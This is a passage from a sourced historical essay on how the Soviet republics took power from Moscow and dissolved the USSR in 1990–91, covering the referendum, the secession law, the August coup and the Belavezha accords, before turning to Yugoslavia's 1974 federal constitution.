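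But the Supreme Soviet had the ministries, the budget and the officials. On 30 March its newly elected deputies recognised the Congress as the representative of Estonia's citizens and offered to work with it. They also declared Soviet authority in Estonia unlawful and announced a transition to independence, which the Supreme Soviet then administered. The Congress had a stronger claim to authority but no staff, so the Supreme Soviet was much more useful for ending Soviet rule, even though it had been part of that rule.

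### Lithuania and the blockade

Lithuania's new parliament declared independence on 11 March 1990, two weeks after the election. Gorbachev refused to talk. "We negotiate only with foreign states," he said, according to the Canadian communist weekly Pacific Tribune (1990). The Tribune also reported that Soviet officials had hinted Lithuania might soon have to pay world prices in hard currency for what it bought.

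In April Moscow went further, stopping oil deliveries to Lithuania and cutting off most of its gas. Factories closed and petrol ran short. At the end of June the Lithuanian parliament offered to suspend the declaration once negotiations with Moscow began, and Moscow then lifted the blockade.

Neither side had won. The central government had done serious damage through its control of the pipelines, but it had no comparable hold over the people who worked in Lithuania's ministries, and the elected government stayed in office without withdrawing its claim. The Lithuanian government also survived January 1991, when Soviet troops killed civilians in Vilnius and seized buildings there.

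The Soviet Union could have continued largely unchanged without Lithuania, which had fewer than four million people, but not without Russia.

### Russia turns against the centre

On 12 June 1990 the Russian Congress declared that Russia's laws took precedence over Soviet ones and that the resources on Russia's territory belonged to Russia. The evidence in *The Makeup and Breakup of Ethnofederal States* (Hale 2005) suggests that the declaration had support beyond Boris Yeltsin's allies and was not just part of his personal fight with Gorbachev. Yeltsin had become the Congress's chairman only the month before, narrowly and on the third ballot, so he could not have forced the declaration through. His conservative Communist predecessor, Vitaly Vorotnikov, put forward the first draft. Democratic Russia had less than a third of the seats, so the declaration could not have passed without the votes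 of many deputies who disliked Yeltsin.

Hale attributes the motive to money and elections. Russia supplied the other republics with oil and gas far below market prices, and by his reading of the data it was a net donor to the union. Russian leaders could do little about this while they answered to the Communist Party's leadership, but they had a reason to object once they answered to voters in Russia. Vorotnikov and probably most of the deputies who voted with him still wanted Russia to stay in the Soviet Union.

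The idea of Russia leaving the Soviet Union gained ground quickly. When the nationalist writer Valentin Rasputin suggested it in the Soviet parliament in 1989, he meant it as a complaint, to show how absurd the situation was.

Russia's declaration made it much safer for other republics to issue their own, because Moscow could hardly punish Moldova or Ukraine for copying Russia. Ukraine declared sovereignty in July, and the remaining republics followed by the end of the year.

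Yeltsin then began to use the Russian republic's institutions as a second central government. His team backed a plan to move to a market economy in 500 days. Gorbachev rejected it, since it would have given the republics much more control than he would accept. Acting on its own, the Russian leadership then challenged the union's ownership of property in Russia and, in Hale's words, "destroyed the Soviet banking system". This left Gorbachev with less money to reward loyal republics or win back restless ones, and made his promises to them less believable.

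### Whose orders did people obey?

By the autumn of 1990, a factory director in Russia might work under a Soviet ministry while the Russian parliament told him that his factory was Russian property and that Russian law took priority over Soviet law. The local tax office collected taxes that the Soviet government expected to receive, while the Russian government, also in Moscow, told the office to keep them.

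A republic could defeat the union without force by keeping the taxes it collected. Turnover tax, which was built into the price of goods and was one of the main sources of revenue, was collected locally and then passed upwards. Republic governments began withholding the money in the autumn of 1990, following Russia's example. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Gorbachev told the Soviet parliament on 27 December that Yeltsin had cut Russia's payment to the union budget by 85 percent and that the union would enter 1991 without a budget. He warned that there would soon be no money for soldiers' pay or pensions.

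The republics also legislated on almost everything else. Lists of translated laws and articles in JPRS's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1991), a US government publication, and in other issues from the series illustrate the range. Lithuania introduced its own customs tariff in February 1991, and in April JPRS listed a law giving Russia its own tax service. Even republics whose governments were not trying to leave the union were doing much the same. JPRS lists a property law from Byelorussia, a law on enterprises from Uzbekistan and a law founding a national bank in Tajikistan, all published between December 1990 and March 1991.

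Soviet legislators could pass laws much more easily than they could get anyone to follow them. In *Soviet Constitutional Law*, the lawyer Lowry Wyman (1990) referred to the "countless new laws" that legislators had promulgated without enforcing. The Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, conceded in a speech that control over the economy was slipping and that enterprises were failing to fill orders and honour contracts (*The "Ryzhkov Plan"*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). So in many cases, a factory director who received two sets of instructions probably followed neither and did whatever kept the factory running.

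Soviet planning also gave the republics a way to put pressure on one another through supplies. Planners had concentrated production in a few gigantic plants that depended on one another across republic borders. From early 1991, as Leijonhufvud describes in *The Nature of the Depression in the Former Soviet Union*, republics threatened to withhold deliveries from each other, and the threats worked because one missing shipment could halt production in another republic. Withholding supplies could harm other republics, but it did not enable a republic to run its own economy, and it made all of them poorer.

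### The referendum of March 1991

Gorbachev tried to break the deadlock by bypassing the republics' leaders. In December 1990 he proposed the first referendum in Soviet history. On 17 March 1991 the government asked citizens whether they thought it necessary to preserve the Soviet Union as "a renewed federation of equal sovereign republics" that would guarantee everyone's rights and freedoms.

As critics complained at the time, the ballot question combined several questions in one, and voters who wanted a looser union could not say so. The threshold was also low, since half of the electorate had to take part and half of those had to vote yes. Just over a quarter of registered voters could therefore pass the measure, whereas the 1990 law on secession required two-thirds of a republic's entire electorate.

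The official result was a clear majority for the union. Of 185.6 million registered voters, 148.6 million (80 percent) took part and 113.5 million voted yes, which was 76 percent of those who took part and about 61 percent of all registered voters. Within days the Soviet parliament decreed that the decision was "final and binding on the whole territory of the USSR" (Supreme Council of the USSR, 1991).

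The same decree named six republics whose authorities had refused to hold the vote: Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova. The three Baltic republics and Georgia held their own votes on independence. Most of the other nine governments cooperated in ways that suited them. The Helsinki Commission collected the official figures, which the table below gives as percentages.

| Republic | What its leaders did with the question | Turnout | Yes to the union | Yes to the added question |
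|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Added one on creating an elected Russian presidency | 75 | 73 | 70 |
| Ukraine | Added one on joining a union on the basis of Ukraine's declaration of sovereignty | 84 | 70 | 80 |
| Uzbekistan | Added one on staying in the union as a sovereign republic with equal rights | Not reported | 94 | 94 |
| Kyrgyzstan | Added a similar one | 93 | 94 | Not reported |
| Kazakhstan | Replaced it with a question about a union of "sovereign states" | 88 | 94 (to the new wording) | None |
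| Azerbaijan | Kept it (reports of an added question conflict) | 75 | 92 | Not reported |
| Byelorussia | Kept it | 83 | 83 | None |
| Tajikistan | Kept it | 94 | 96 | None |
| Turkmenistan | Kept it | 98 | 98 | None |

Some of these numbers are suspect. Azerbaijan's Popular Front put turnout there at 20 to 25 percent, and Uzbekistan's opposition movement said fewer than 40 percent had voted in that republic. Soviet television gave hours to the yes campaign and almost no time to its opponents. The figures look more believable in Ukraine and Russia, where opposition was stronger and foreign observers watched some polling stations.

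Ukrainian voters seem to have contradicted themselves, since 70 percent voted for Gorbachev's federation and 80 percent for a union based on Ukraine's declaration of sovereignty. In that declaration, Ukraine claimed the right to an army, a currency and a foreign policy, which the federation Gorbachev had in mind could not allow. Most likely, many people wanted some kind of union but had no firm view about which kind. Ukraine's Communist leadership had wanted to ask only Gorbachev's question. Leonid Kravchuk, the parliament's chairman, proposed the second question as a compromise, and about a third of the Communist majority broke with the party's leader to vote for it. Three western regions added a question on full independence, and about 85 percent of voters there said yes.

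Yeltsin gained more from the referendum than Gorbachev did. About as many Russians voted to create a presidency that everyone expected Yeltsin to win as voted for the union. The next day, the committee that ran the Russian parliament between sessions, which Yeltsin chaired, made approval easier by ruling that the measure needed a majority only of those who had voted, although Yeltsin had earlier spoken of a majority of all registered voters. His opponents had used similar methods, and seven regions of Russia, including Tatarstan and Smolensk, had refused to put his question to voters at all. In June he won the election and became the first leader in Russia's history to hold office by popular vote, which Gorbachev had never faced.

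Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbaev, did not restore the official wording. He told a newspaper a month later that Gorbachev or his aides had telephoned him every day to try to make him do so.

The voting in Latvia also shows in unusual detail who took orders from whom. The Latvian parliament had ruled that the referendum had no legal force there, while the Soviet parliament had authorised local councils, workplaces and army units to organise it themselves. Commission staff found that managers loyal to the Latvian parliament refused to let their schools and council offices be used. The army and factories under union ministries did take part. Of the first 178 polling stations to open, 129 were on military premises. In Rēzekne, a largely non-Latvian town, a newspaper editor said that party officials and the Soviet prosecutor had threatened him with prison for declining to print an appeal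 to vote. People mostly seem to have obeyed whichever authority ran their workplace, though this division overlapped a good deal with political sympathy and ethnic background.

A month later the Commission's staff found almost no sign that the referendum had affected relations between Moscow and the republics. They concluded that unless Moscow used force, the republics could counter almost any manoeuvre it tried.

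### The union treaty and the coup

That left Gorbachev to negotiate with the republics. He had published a draft of a new union treaty in November 1990, and every republic had objected to it, including the usually cooperative ones in Central Asia. The draft of March 1991 offered them more. It acknowledged their declarations of sovereignty, recognised them as owners of their natural resources, and let them make treaties and exchange diplomats with foreign states. But Moscow would keep the armed forces and a single currency, and union law would still prevail within the union's areas of authority. A constitutional court would settle disputes about the limits of that authority, but the draft did not specify who would sit on it.

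On 23 April Gorbachev and the leaders of nine republics agreed to proceed with a renewed union. The final text of the treaty appeared on 15 August, and the first signing was due on 20 August, according to the Presidential Library's *All-Union referendum on 'Preservation of renovated Union'*.

On 18 August a group of senior union officials, including the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they declared a state of emergency. Valentin Pavlov, the prime minister, later wrote that the issue had been "the replacement of the Soviet government with the Russian one on all questions". Anatoly Lukyanov, the chairman of the Soviet parliament, whom many regard as the brains behind the coup, traced the union's collapse to Russia's declaration of sovereignty. Both men had good reason to shift the blame to Yeltsin,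 but their complaint fits what Russia had been doing to the union's banks and budget.

Yeltsin responded as a head of government. He declared the coup illegal and told local authorities to follow the Russian constitution and his own decrees. He then claimed command of all army, KGB and interior ministry units on Russian territory and appointed a general, Konstantin Kobets, to lead them. Hale recounts that another general, Aleksandr Lebed, had advised Yeltsin to claim command instead of calling on soldiers to disobey. The advice was shrewd because an officer who refused the plotters' orders could now say he was obeying an elected president, which was much easier than saying he had mutinied. The governor of a single Russian province could not have given officers that justification.

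Tens of thousands of people gathered around the Russian parliament building. The plotters planned to storm it, but key units, including some of the KGB's best troops, refused. By 21 August the coup was over. The decrees had not worked quite as written, since few officers placed themselves under Yeltsin's command, and his call for a national strike mostly failed. The plotters' own hesitation must also have helped him. Russia repealed most of the decrees on 9 September, but by then nobody could be sure that the whole Soviet army would obey any one person in a crisis.

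The Baltic parliaments acted before the outcome of the coup was clear. Estonia's parliament passed its resolution on independent statehood on 20 August.

### Russia takes over the union

In the weeks after the coup, Russian officials took posts in the union's institutions. Yeltsin's prime minister, Ivan Silaev, became head of the Soviet Union's provisional government. Meanwhile, Yeltsin used decrees to dismantle what remained of the party's power. He suspended the Russian Communist Party in August, and in November he banned both it and the Soviet party on Russian soil. The bans removed the organisation that had allowed one leadership to rule through fifteen republican governments.

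The takeover alarmed the other republics. On 30 August Kravchuk publicly asked whether transitional bodies full of Russians could "defend the interests of other republics". He had particular reason to worry because Yeltsin's press secretary had just suggested that Russia might claim Ukrainian territory if Ukraine left the union. Kravchuk wrote in his memoirs that he came to see Yeltsin's Russia as an imperial threat in its own right. The Ukrainian parliament had already declared independence, subject to a referendum on 1 December, and Ukraine's leaders used remarks like the press secretary's to win support for independence.

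### Leaders who had not asked for independence

The presidents of the Central Asian republics, by contrast, did not campaign for independence during these years. Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan opposed holding the March referendum, arguing that his people already obviously wanted to stay in the union, and Saparmurad Niyazov of Turkmenistan worried that food shortages might spoil the result. Even a leader of Tajikistan's opposition Democratic Party told a Western reporter that he hoped for a federation like the European Community.

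Republic leaders such as Nazarbaev wanted more control over their own affairs and took it when the risk was low. They demanded changes to the union treaty, claimed their republics' natural resources and passed banking and enterprise laws. They could do this safely because Estonians, Lithuanians and Russians had taken the risks first. These leaders probably preferred a union too weak to dismiss them but still rich enough to send their republics money.

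That arrangement depended on Russia. After Ukrainians voted for independence in December, Nazarbaev and the other Central Asian leaders still wanted a union, and Hale argues that a much smaller one was possible. Yeltsin instead joined the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus in declaring that the Soviet Union no longer existed, without consulting the Central Asians. Their republics already had presidencies, parliaments and cabinets, which became the governments of independent states.

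## Did the right to secede matter?

Every Soviet constitution from 1924 on gave the union republics the right to leave. By the end of 1991 all fifteen were independent, yet none had completed the legal procedure for secession. Vladimir Putin has since blamed the clause for the breakup, but it is not clear that the clause had any effect.

### The clause before 1990

Article 4 of the constitution that the Second Congress of Soviets approved in 1924 let each republic withdraw freely from the union. The Congress of Soviets could change the constitution's other fundamental principles on its own authority, but Article 6 required the approval of every member republic to limit or remove the right to withdraw.

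Stalin's constitution of 1936 kept the right as Article 17 but dropped the requirement for every republic's approval. The 1977 constitution kept it, as Article 72, in almost the same words. None of the three constitutions explained how a republic should secede, who would decide, or what would happen to the army bases and the debts, and for 66 years there was no law on the subject either.

Advocating secession was dangerous even though the Soviet constitution allowed it. Levko Lukianenko, a Ukrainian lawyer, helped found a small underground group in 1959 that wanted Ukraine to leave the union by constitutional means. In 1961 a Soviet court sentenced him to death, and a higher court reduced the sentence to fifteen years. In 1991 he helped draft Ukraine's declaration of independence. The Helsinki Commission's *Report on Ukraine's Referendum on Independence and Presidential Election* (1991) lists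 him among the candidates for president that December.

### Why Stalin kept it

The 1936 draft went through nearly five months of public discussion, and one proposed amendment would have deleted Article 17, which gave republics the right to secede. Its supporters argued that no republic wanted to secede, so the article had no practical importance. Stalin answered them on 25 November in a speech to a congress of soviets, published as *On the Draft Constitution of the U.S.S.R* (1936). He agreed that no republic wanted to leave, but said that deleting the article would violate the voluntary character of the union. He added that no republic wanted to subjugate another either, and that this was no reason to delete the article on equal rights.

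This cost him nothing, since he was sure that nobody would use the right. But he was oddly careful about who should have it. Another amendment would have let autonomous republics rise to the rank of union republic once they were developed enough. Stalin rejected it, pointing out that the Tatar republic was more advanced than the Kazakh one, which was about to be promoted while the Tatar one was not. He proposed three other tests:

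- The republic had to lie on the edge of the Soviet Union, preferably next to a foreign state. Otherwise it could not seriously raise the question of leaving, and the right would be a "meaningless scrap of paper". The Tatars and the Bashkirs had Soviet territory on all sides and would have nowhere to go, he said, and the delegates laughed.
- The nation that gave the republic its name had to form a more or less compact majority there. The Crimean Tatars did not, so Crimea failed.
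- The population had to be more than about a million, because a smaller state could not defend itself against "imperialist beasts of prey".

The first and third of these test whether a territory could survive as an independent country. Stalin was therefore choosing territories that could plausibly become independent states, although he assured his audience that none ever would.

Moscow did not apply the tests strictly. Kazakhstan passed, although the 1939 census found that Kazakhs were well under half of its population. Karelia, on the Finnish border, became a union republic in 1940 with about half a million people, most of them Russians. Moscow demoted it to an autonomous republic in 1956, and it is part of Russia today. Still, most of the fifteen republics that held the right to secede in 1990 fit the tests fairly well, and the tests explain why Tatarstan, with a larger population than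 Estonia, did not hold that right.

### The law of April 1990

On 3 April 1990, three weeks after Lithuania declared independence, the Soviet parliament passed the first law on how a republic could use its right, translated in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Law on Secession from the USSR* (1990). A republic that wanted to leave had to go through these steps:

1. The republic's parliament called a referendum, either on its own initiative or because a tenth of the republic's resident voters had signed a petition.
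2. The vote took place between six and nine months later. All Soviet citizens who lived permanently in the republic could take part, including those who had moved there from other republics.
3. Two-thirds of everyone entitled to vote had to vote for secession. If they did not, the republic had to wait at least ten years before it could ask again.
4. The Soviet parliament checked whether the republic had followed the law. If it had not, the parliament ordered a repeat vote within three months. The parliament also sent the results to all the other republics and autonomous units, so that they could consider how the secession would affect them.
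5. The Congress of People's Deputies set a transition period of up to five years, during which Soviet law stayed in force in the republic.
6. In the last year of the transition the republic could hold a second referendum, and it had to hold one if a tenth of the voters demanded it. If fewer than two-thirds of the electorate confirmed the decision, the secession was cancelled.
7. The Congress met again to confirm that the parties had settled their claims. Only then was the republic independent.

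A republic that used all the time allowed would have needed almost six years to secede, and it would have negotiated from a weak position throughout. The law required agreement on union property, debts, existing contracts between factories, and the status of any land the republic had not held when it joined the union. The land requirement would have reopened the question of Crimea, which Moscow had transferred from Russia to Ukraine in 1954, and of the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda, which Germany held when Lithuania entered the union in 1940. The republic also had to pay the costs of anyone who chose to move away.

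The Congress made the final decision, and deputies from the rest of the union would have had a large majority there. Article 20 set no deadline for the decision and did not oblige the Congress to agree.

Under Article 3, a republic could also lose territory even if it voted to secede. Autonomous units inside the republic voted separately and could choose to stay in the Soviet Union. Where another ethnic group formed a local majority, officials had to count the votes there separately, and the area's status became subject to negotiation.

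### How many votes would have been enough?

Because the threshold was two-thirds of the electorate, staying at home had the same effect as voting no. Opponents of independence therefore did not need to campaign or even vote. At 85 percent turnout, about 78 percent of voters had to vote yes. At 75 percent turnout, the requirement rose to 89 percent, and below two-thirds turnout even a unanimous vote would fail.

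Five of the votes held in 1991 show how much difference this made. The last two columns are calculations from the published results.

| Republic | Date | Turnout (%) | Yes among those voting (%) | Yes needed at that turnout (%) | Yes among all eligible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 9 February | 84.8 | 90.5 | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| Estonia | 3 March | 82.9 | 77.8 | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| Latvia | 3 March | 87.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 64.5 |
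| Armenia | 21 September | 95 | 99 | 70 | 94 |
| Ukraine | 1 December | 84.2 | 90.3 | 79.2 | 76.0 |

Lithuania, Armenia and Ukraine would have met the law's threshold. *On the Polish National and Territorial Autonomy in Lithuania* (Sirutavičius, 2017) reports just over 2,028,000 yes votes in Lithuania from an electorate of 2,652,738. The law required about 260,000 fewer. *Estonia, Latvia vote for independence* (Low, 1991) noted within days of the vote that Estonia and Latvia would both have fallen about two percentage points short. Estonia would have passed with the same yes share if turnout had reached 86 percent.

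Many of the people who had moved to Estonia and Latvia under Soviet rule supported independence. The Helsinki Commission, which had observers at both votes, estimated that about half of the non-Baltic population voted for it. Even with that support, the two republics would have missed the threshold and had to wait until 2001 to try again.

These results are only a rough guide to what would have happened under the law. Most of the votes were held on other terms, and a binding referendum that could not be repeated for ten years if it failed might have brought out more supporters. Lithuania's leaders gave just over three weeks' notice of their vote, and Ukraine's gave just over three months, so both would have broken the six-month rule. Ukraine's parliament had set a much easier test, making the result binding if half of the electorate took part.

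The separate local counts would have caused trouble even for the republics that passed. In Lithuania's mainly Polish Šalčininkai district, only a quarter of the electorate voted, and barely half of those said yes, or 13 percent of everyone eligible. In the mainly Polish district around Vilnius, 24 percent of eligible voters said yes. One Polish activist told a newspaper that if Lithuania left the union, a Polish autonomous region should stay in it. But the other 80 percent or so should not be counted as supporters of Moscow. Sirutavičius cites Polish politicians who blamed local Communist officials for quietly boycotting the vote, and a Lithuanian deputy who thought many of those who stayed at home were still undecided.

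Crimea would have been a bigger problem. It became an autonomous republic within Ukraine in February 1991, so the law would have entitled it to decide for itself. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Ukrainian Independence Referendum* (1991), 54 percent of Crimeans who voted that December supported independence, but on a turnout of 67.5 percent this was only 37 percent of the electorate. Ukraine's rules treated Crimea as one region among many in a vote that had succeeded everywhere, but under the Soviet law Moscow could have used the same ballots to argue that Crimea had not agreed to leave.

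### Why the Baltic governments refused to secede

The Baltic governments said that their countries had never lawfully joined the Soviet Union and so had nothing to secede from. In August 1939 Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact whose secret terms divided eastern Europe between them. Soviet troops occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940, and that summer parliaments chosen under occupation asked to join the union.

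Lithuania's deputies therefore avoided the language of secession in their declaration of 11 March 1990, printed in Refworld's *Act No. I-12 of 1990 on the Re-Establishment of the State* (1990). They re-established the powers that "foreign forces" had abolished in 1940. They held that the country's founding acts of 1918 and 1920 had never lost their legal effect and that no other state's constitution was valid in Lithuania. This ruled out the whole Soviet constitution, including Article 72.

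Latvia's deputies followed on 4 May. The Supreme Soviet of the Latvian SSR's *Declaration on the Renewal of Independence* declared the July 1940 decision to join the union void from the start. The Museum of the Occupation of Latvia's *May 4th Restoration of Independence of the Republic of Latvia* explains the deputies' reasoning that, because the 1940 elections had been illegal, the pre-war republic still existed in law and needed only to regain its powers. More than 50 countries still recognised it. The deputies still planned a transition period and negotiations with Moscow, because they could not yet enforce what they had declared.

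The argument suited Estonia and Latvia, which would probably have failed the test in the Soviet law. But Lithuania, which would have passed easily, also refused the test and had committed itself to its position three weeks before the law existed, so the Baltic leaders seem to have meant what they said. They also had a good practical reason to say it. If they had applied to leave under Article 72, they would have conceded that their countries were members of the Soviet Union, and Western governments that had never recognised the annexation would have had less reason to support them.

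For a long time this made them reluctant to hold any vote on independence. According to the Helsinki Commission, they pointed out that the Soviet Union had taken them over without a referendum, and they wanted to avoid even appearing to follow the secession law. They changed their minds in January 1991, after Soviet forces had killed civilians in Vilnius and with Gorbachev's referendum on the union approaching. They needed evidence of public support before he could claim it for himself. Western governments had also encouraged Lithuania to hold a vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Faces New Clash With Lithuania*.

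Lithuania's leaders called their independence vote a public opinion poll, and an election commission official told a journalist that it was not a referendum and had no threshold. Gorbachev declared it invalid anyway, four days before it took place. In Estonia, politicians argued over whether the principle of legal continuity was compatible with a vote open to people who were not citizens of the pre-war republic, according to *Taking back what was theirs* by the public broadcaster ERR News. If Estonia had never stopped being a state, there was little reason to let settlers vote on its existence. The authorities let all residents except serving Soviet soldiers vote, accepting some legal inconsistency in exchange for a result that was harder to dismiss.

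In March 1991 Anatoly Lukyanov, the chairman of the Soviet parliament, repeated that republics wanting independence had to follow the law, according to Deseret News' *76% in Soviet referendum voted to preserve country*. The heads of the three Baltic parliaments replied in April that their countries "do not constitute a part of the USSR", in a statement reprinted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Baltic States Reject Referendum* (1991).

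The August coup ended the argument before either side had given way. On 21 August, Latvia's parliament cut short its transition period by passing the law *On the Statehood of the Republic of Latvia* (1991, translation on Likumi.lv). The deputies cited their own declaration, the March vote, and the coup's destruction of the Soviet authorities with whom they were supposed to negotiate. On 6 September the Soviet Union's new State Council, made up of Gorbachev and the leaders of the republics, recognised all three Baltic states as independent without asking for the two-thirds vote or transition period that Soviet law required.

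### Armenia tries the legal route

Armenia was the only republic that set out to follow the law on secession, as the Helsinki Commission's *The Armenian Referendum on Independence* (1991) noted a few weeks after the vote. Its parliament called the referendum on 1 March 1991 and held it on 21 September, a little over six months later, as the law required. Official figures put turnout at 95 percent and the yes vote at 99 percent. Parliament unanimously declared independence two days after the vote.

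The observers thought full independence might still take several years. Armenia's government was waiting for serious negotiations with Moscow over what each side owed the other. The Armenians had completed the first part of the secession procedure, but the Congress of People's Deputies, which was supposed to set the transition period and confirm the final departure, had held its last session at the beginning of September.

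People still invoke the law in other disputes. Azerbaijan declared independence on 30 August 1991 without holding the separate vote that the law required in Nagorno-Karabakh, its mainly Armenian autonomous region. Armenian writers cite this as evidence that Azerbaijan left the union illegally and had no right to take the region with it.

### Belavezha and the treaty of 1922

A week after Ukraine's referendum, Boris Yeltsin, Leonid Kravchuk and the Belarusian leader Stanislav Shushkevich met in Belarus and signed the Belavezha accords, which ended the Soviet Union. The Helsinki Commission called the referendum the "direct impetus" for the meeting.

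None of the three used Article 72. They signed the *Agreement on the Creation of a Commonwealth of Independent States* (1991, text in "The World and Japan" Database) as "originator states" of the Soviet Union under the Union Treaty of 1922, and in that capacity confirmed that the union no longer existed. They barred the use of Soviet law on their territory and declared an end to the work of Soviet agencies there. They also recognised each other's existing borders and set up a loose Commonwealth of Independent States, which other former republics could join.

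The signers had practical reasons to choose this formula. Of the three republics, only Ukraine had voted for independence. Russia and Belarus had held no such vote, and in March large majorities in both had voted to preserve the union. Neither could have met the conditions of the 1990 law without starting a new campaign and waiting at least six months. If Russia had seceded by itself, the remaining Soviet Union, made up of Kazakhstan and its neighbours, would have had a legal claim to the Soviet army and the seat at the United Nations. Declaring the whole union at an end avoided both problems because no republic then had to secede.

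The formula was legally weak. The treaty of 1922 had a fourth founder, the Transcaucasian republic, which no longer existed, and none of its three successors was at the meeting. The founders had given each republic a right to withdraw, which is hard to read as a power for three members to abolish the union on behalf of the rest. Kazakhstan had not been a separate republic in 1922. The Soviet Union had also replaced its constitution twice since then, so it was doubtful whether the treaty was still in force.

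This did not much trouble the signers' parliaments. Russia's parliament ratified the agreement on 12 December and cancelled the 1922 treaty the same day, as the Presidential Library's *The Belavezha Accords signed* records. On 21 December eight more republics joined the Commonwealth in Alma-Ata, the capital of Kazakhstan, on an equal footing with the first three. Their consent did more to settle the matter than the argument about founders, because eleven republics then agreed that the union was over, the Baltic states had already left, and Georgia had declared independence in April.

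Even so, the signers could make this argument only because Lenin had won the dispute of 1922. Under Stalin's plan, they would have had no treaty between equal members to cite. They might well have found another justification, because by December 1991 Russia and Ukraine had the power to end the union regardless of its legal documents.

### Did the clause help anyone?

Article 72, which gave the republics the right to secede, was useless as a way out of the Soviet Union, since no republic left by means of it. Even Ukraine's parliament, when it declared independence in August 1991, appealed instead to the right of self-determination in the United Nations Charter and to the danger that the coup had revealed.

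Those who think the clause mattered can point to its effect on the central government. Because the constitution gave republics the right to leave, Gorbachev could not easily argue that the union was indivisible. His officials argued about the procedure instead, which meant accepting that a republic might eventually become independent. Gorbachev could have removed the clause in March 1990, when the Congress was amending the constitution anyway. He chose to attach conditions to it, probably for much the same reason that Stalin had kept it, since deleting it would have meant admitting that the union was not voluntary.

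The clause also gave lawyers grounds to challenge the government. Before the referendum of March 1991, a group of Soviet jurists argued that Gorbachev's question was unlawful. In their view he was really asking whether republics had the right to secede, which was for each republic to decide and not for the union's voters as a whole. The Helsinki Commission reports a similar complaint from a group of reformist deputies in the Soviet parliament. The government dismissed these objections and held the vote, so they had little practical effect. But it did have to answer an argument that would have made little sense in a country whose constitution called it indivisible.

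The commentary in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lithuanian Declaration of Sovereignty* (1990) describes the Baltic strategy as turning Soviet legality against the Soviet centre. That is true of the parliaments, which were Soviet bodies with Soviet powers, but much less true of the secession clause, which Baltic leaders deliberately avoided using. A republic did not need the clause if it had an elected parliament and some other claim to statehood. It is harder to say how a republic with the clause but no elected parliament would have fared, because all fifteen had both by the end of 1990.

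The clause probably made independence easier to imagine and harder for Moscow to condemn, but this depended on leaders who cared whether their condemnation was lawful. Article 17, which had almost the same wording as Article 72, was in force when the court sentenced Lukianenko to death in 1961. Gorbachev answered Lithuania with a blockade and a law that set very demanding conditions for secession, but he left its elected leaders in office.

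## How did the Yugoslav republics take their federation apart?

The Soviet republics gained real power in about two years, mostly against Moscow's wishes, whereas the Yugoslav republics gained theirs earlier and legally, through constitutional changes that Tito supported. By 1980 the Yugoslav republics ran most of the country's politics, and the central institutions were inactive. The collective presidency and the constitutional court had little practice in settling serious disputes, because Tito and the party had done that. After Tito died, the federation had to depend on the presidency and the court.

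### How the republics got their power

The constitutions of 1946, 1953 and 1963 left nearly all important questions to Belgrade. *On Law and Politics in the Federal Balance* (Accetto, 2007) describes three sets of amendments that changed this. In 1967 the republics gained more weight in the house of the federal parliament that represented them. In 1968 Kosovo and Vojvodina, the two provinces inside Serbia, became part of the federal structure in their own right. The 1971 amendments went furthest by requiring federal bodies to get the consent of the republics and provinces on economic questions.

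Tito had proposed this last round in December 1970, according to the official introduction in Wikisource's *Constitution of Yugoslavia (1974)*. A year later he forced out the Croatian leaders who had pressed hardest for republics' rights, then granted much of what they had wanted. He seems to have thought the republics could safely have more power as long as he ultimately decided who used it.

Some lawyers at Belgrade University warned against weakening the federal centre, in a discussion that their faculty journal reported in 1971. The authorities suppressed that issue of the journal, and the sharpest critics lost their posts (Hayden 1992, *The Beginning of the End of Federal Yugoslavia*).

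The constitution of February 1974 listed the federation's powers and left all others to the republics and provinces. If a republic's law conflicted with a federal law, the republic's law usually applied until the Constitutional Court ruled, whereas in the Soviet Union the federal law prevailed.

The republics also had money and weapons. Each republic and province had its own national bank, and the governors of these banks jointly ran monetary policy. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, each also built up a Territorial Defence, a reserve force to resist foreign occupation. The republics paid for these forces and largely commanded them. The federal army was not decentralised in this way.

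### Who could block what

The veto rules in the 1974 system were narrower than they are often described, since a republic could not veto everything. Most of the figures and article numbers below come from *Written Comments of the Republic of Slovenia on Other Written Statements* (2009), which Slovenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote for a case about Kosovo at the International Court of Justice.

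| Body or decision | From each republic | From each province | How it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency (Article 321) | 1 member | 1 member | By majority if the members could not agree |
| Chamber of Republics and Provinces (Article 292) | 12 delegates | 8 delegates | Each delegation could block a decision |
| Federal Chamber (Article 291) | 30 delegates | 20 delegates | By majority |
| Constitutional Court (Article 381) | 2 judges | 1 judge | By majority |
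| Constitutional amendments (Articles 398–402) | Consent of its assembly | Consent of its assembly | All eight had to agree |

A republic could therefore veto constitutional amendments and any law that had to pass the Chamber of Republics and Provinces, which dealt with most major economic legislation. A republic had no formal veto in the Federal Chamber or the Presidency. When the delegations could not agree, federal authorities could issue temporary laws without every republic's consent. Hayden writes that the republics more or less obeyed these laws until 1989.

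A republic's number of seats did not depend on its population. Montenegro, with under 3 percent of the country's people, had as many as Serbia. Voters did not choose either chamber directly, and the Serbian lawyer Miodrag Jovičić complained that both chambers represented the republics rather than the citizens.

In practice the republics had even more control than the rules gave them. Delegates to the Federal Chamber formally answered to their local districts. But according to Janíčko's *Changes in the Attitudes of Slovenian Communist Leaders toward Yugoslav Statehood*, almost as soon as the chamber first met in 1974, delegates grouped themselves by republic, chose coordinators to bargain with one another and asked for instructions from home. Some delegates disliked how this worked. In 1987 the coordinator of the Slovenian delegates told a newspaper that it produced poor compromises, and suggested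 looking for allies in other republics. Slovenia's leaders, however, were giving their delegates stricter orders.

Šturanović (2024) argues in *Federalizam po Ustavu SFRJ iz 1974. godine* that the need for consensus blocked decision-making. That fairly describes the 1980s, but the same rules had caused much less trouble in the 1970s.

### While Tito was the referee

The new Presidency took office on 16 May 1974. At the same session, the federal parliament elected Tito President of the Republic with no limit on his term (Skupščina SFRJ, *Stenografski zapiski*, 1974). The Presidency was supposed to lead the country after Tito, but it began work under him, and he remained the final judge of disputes between republics.

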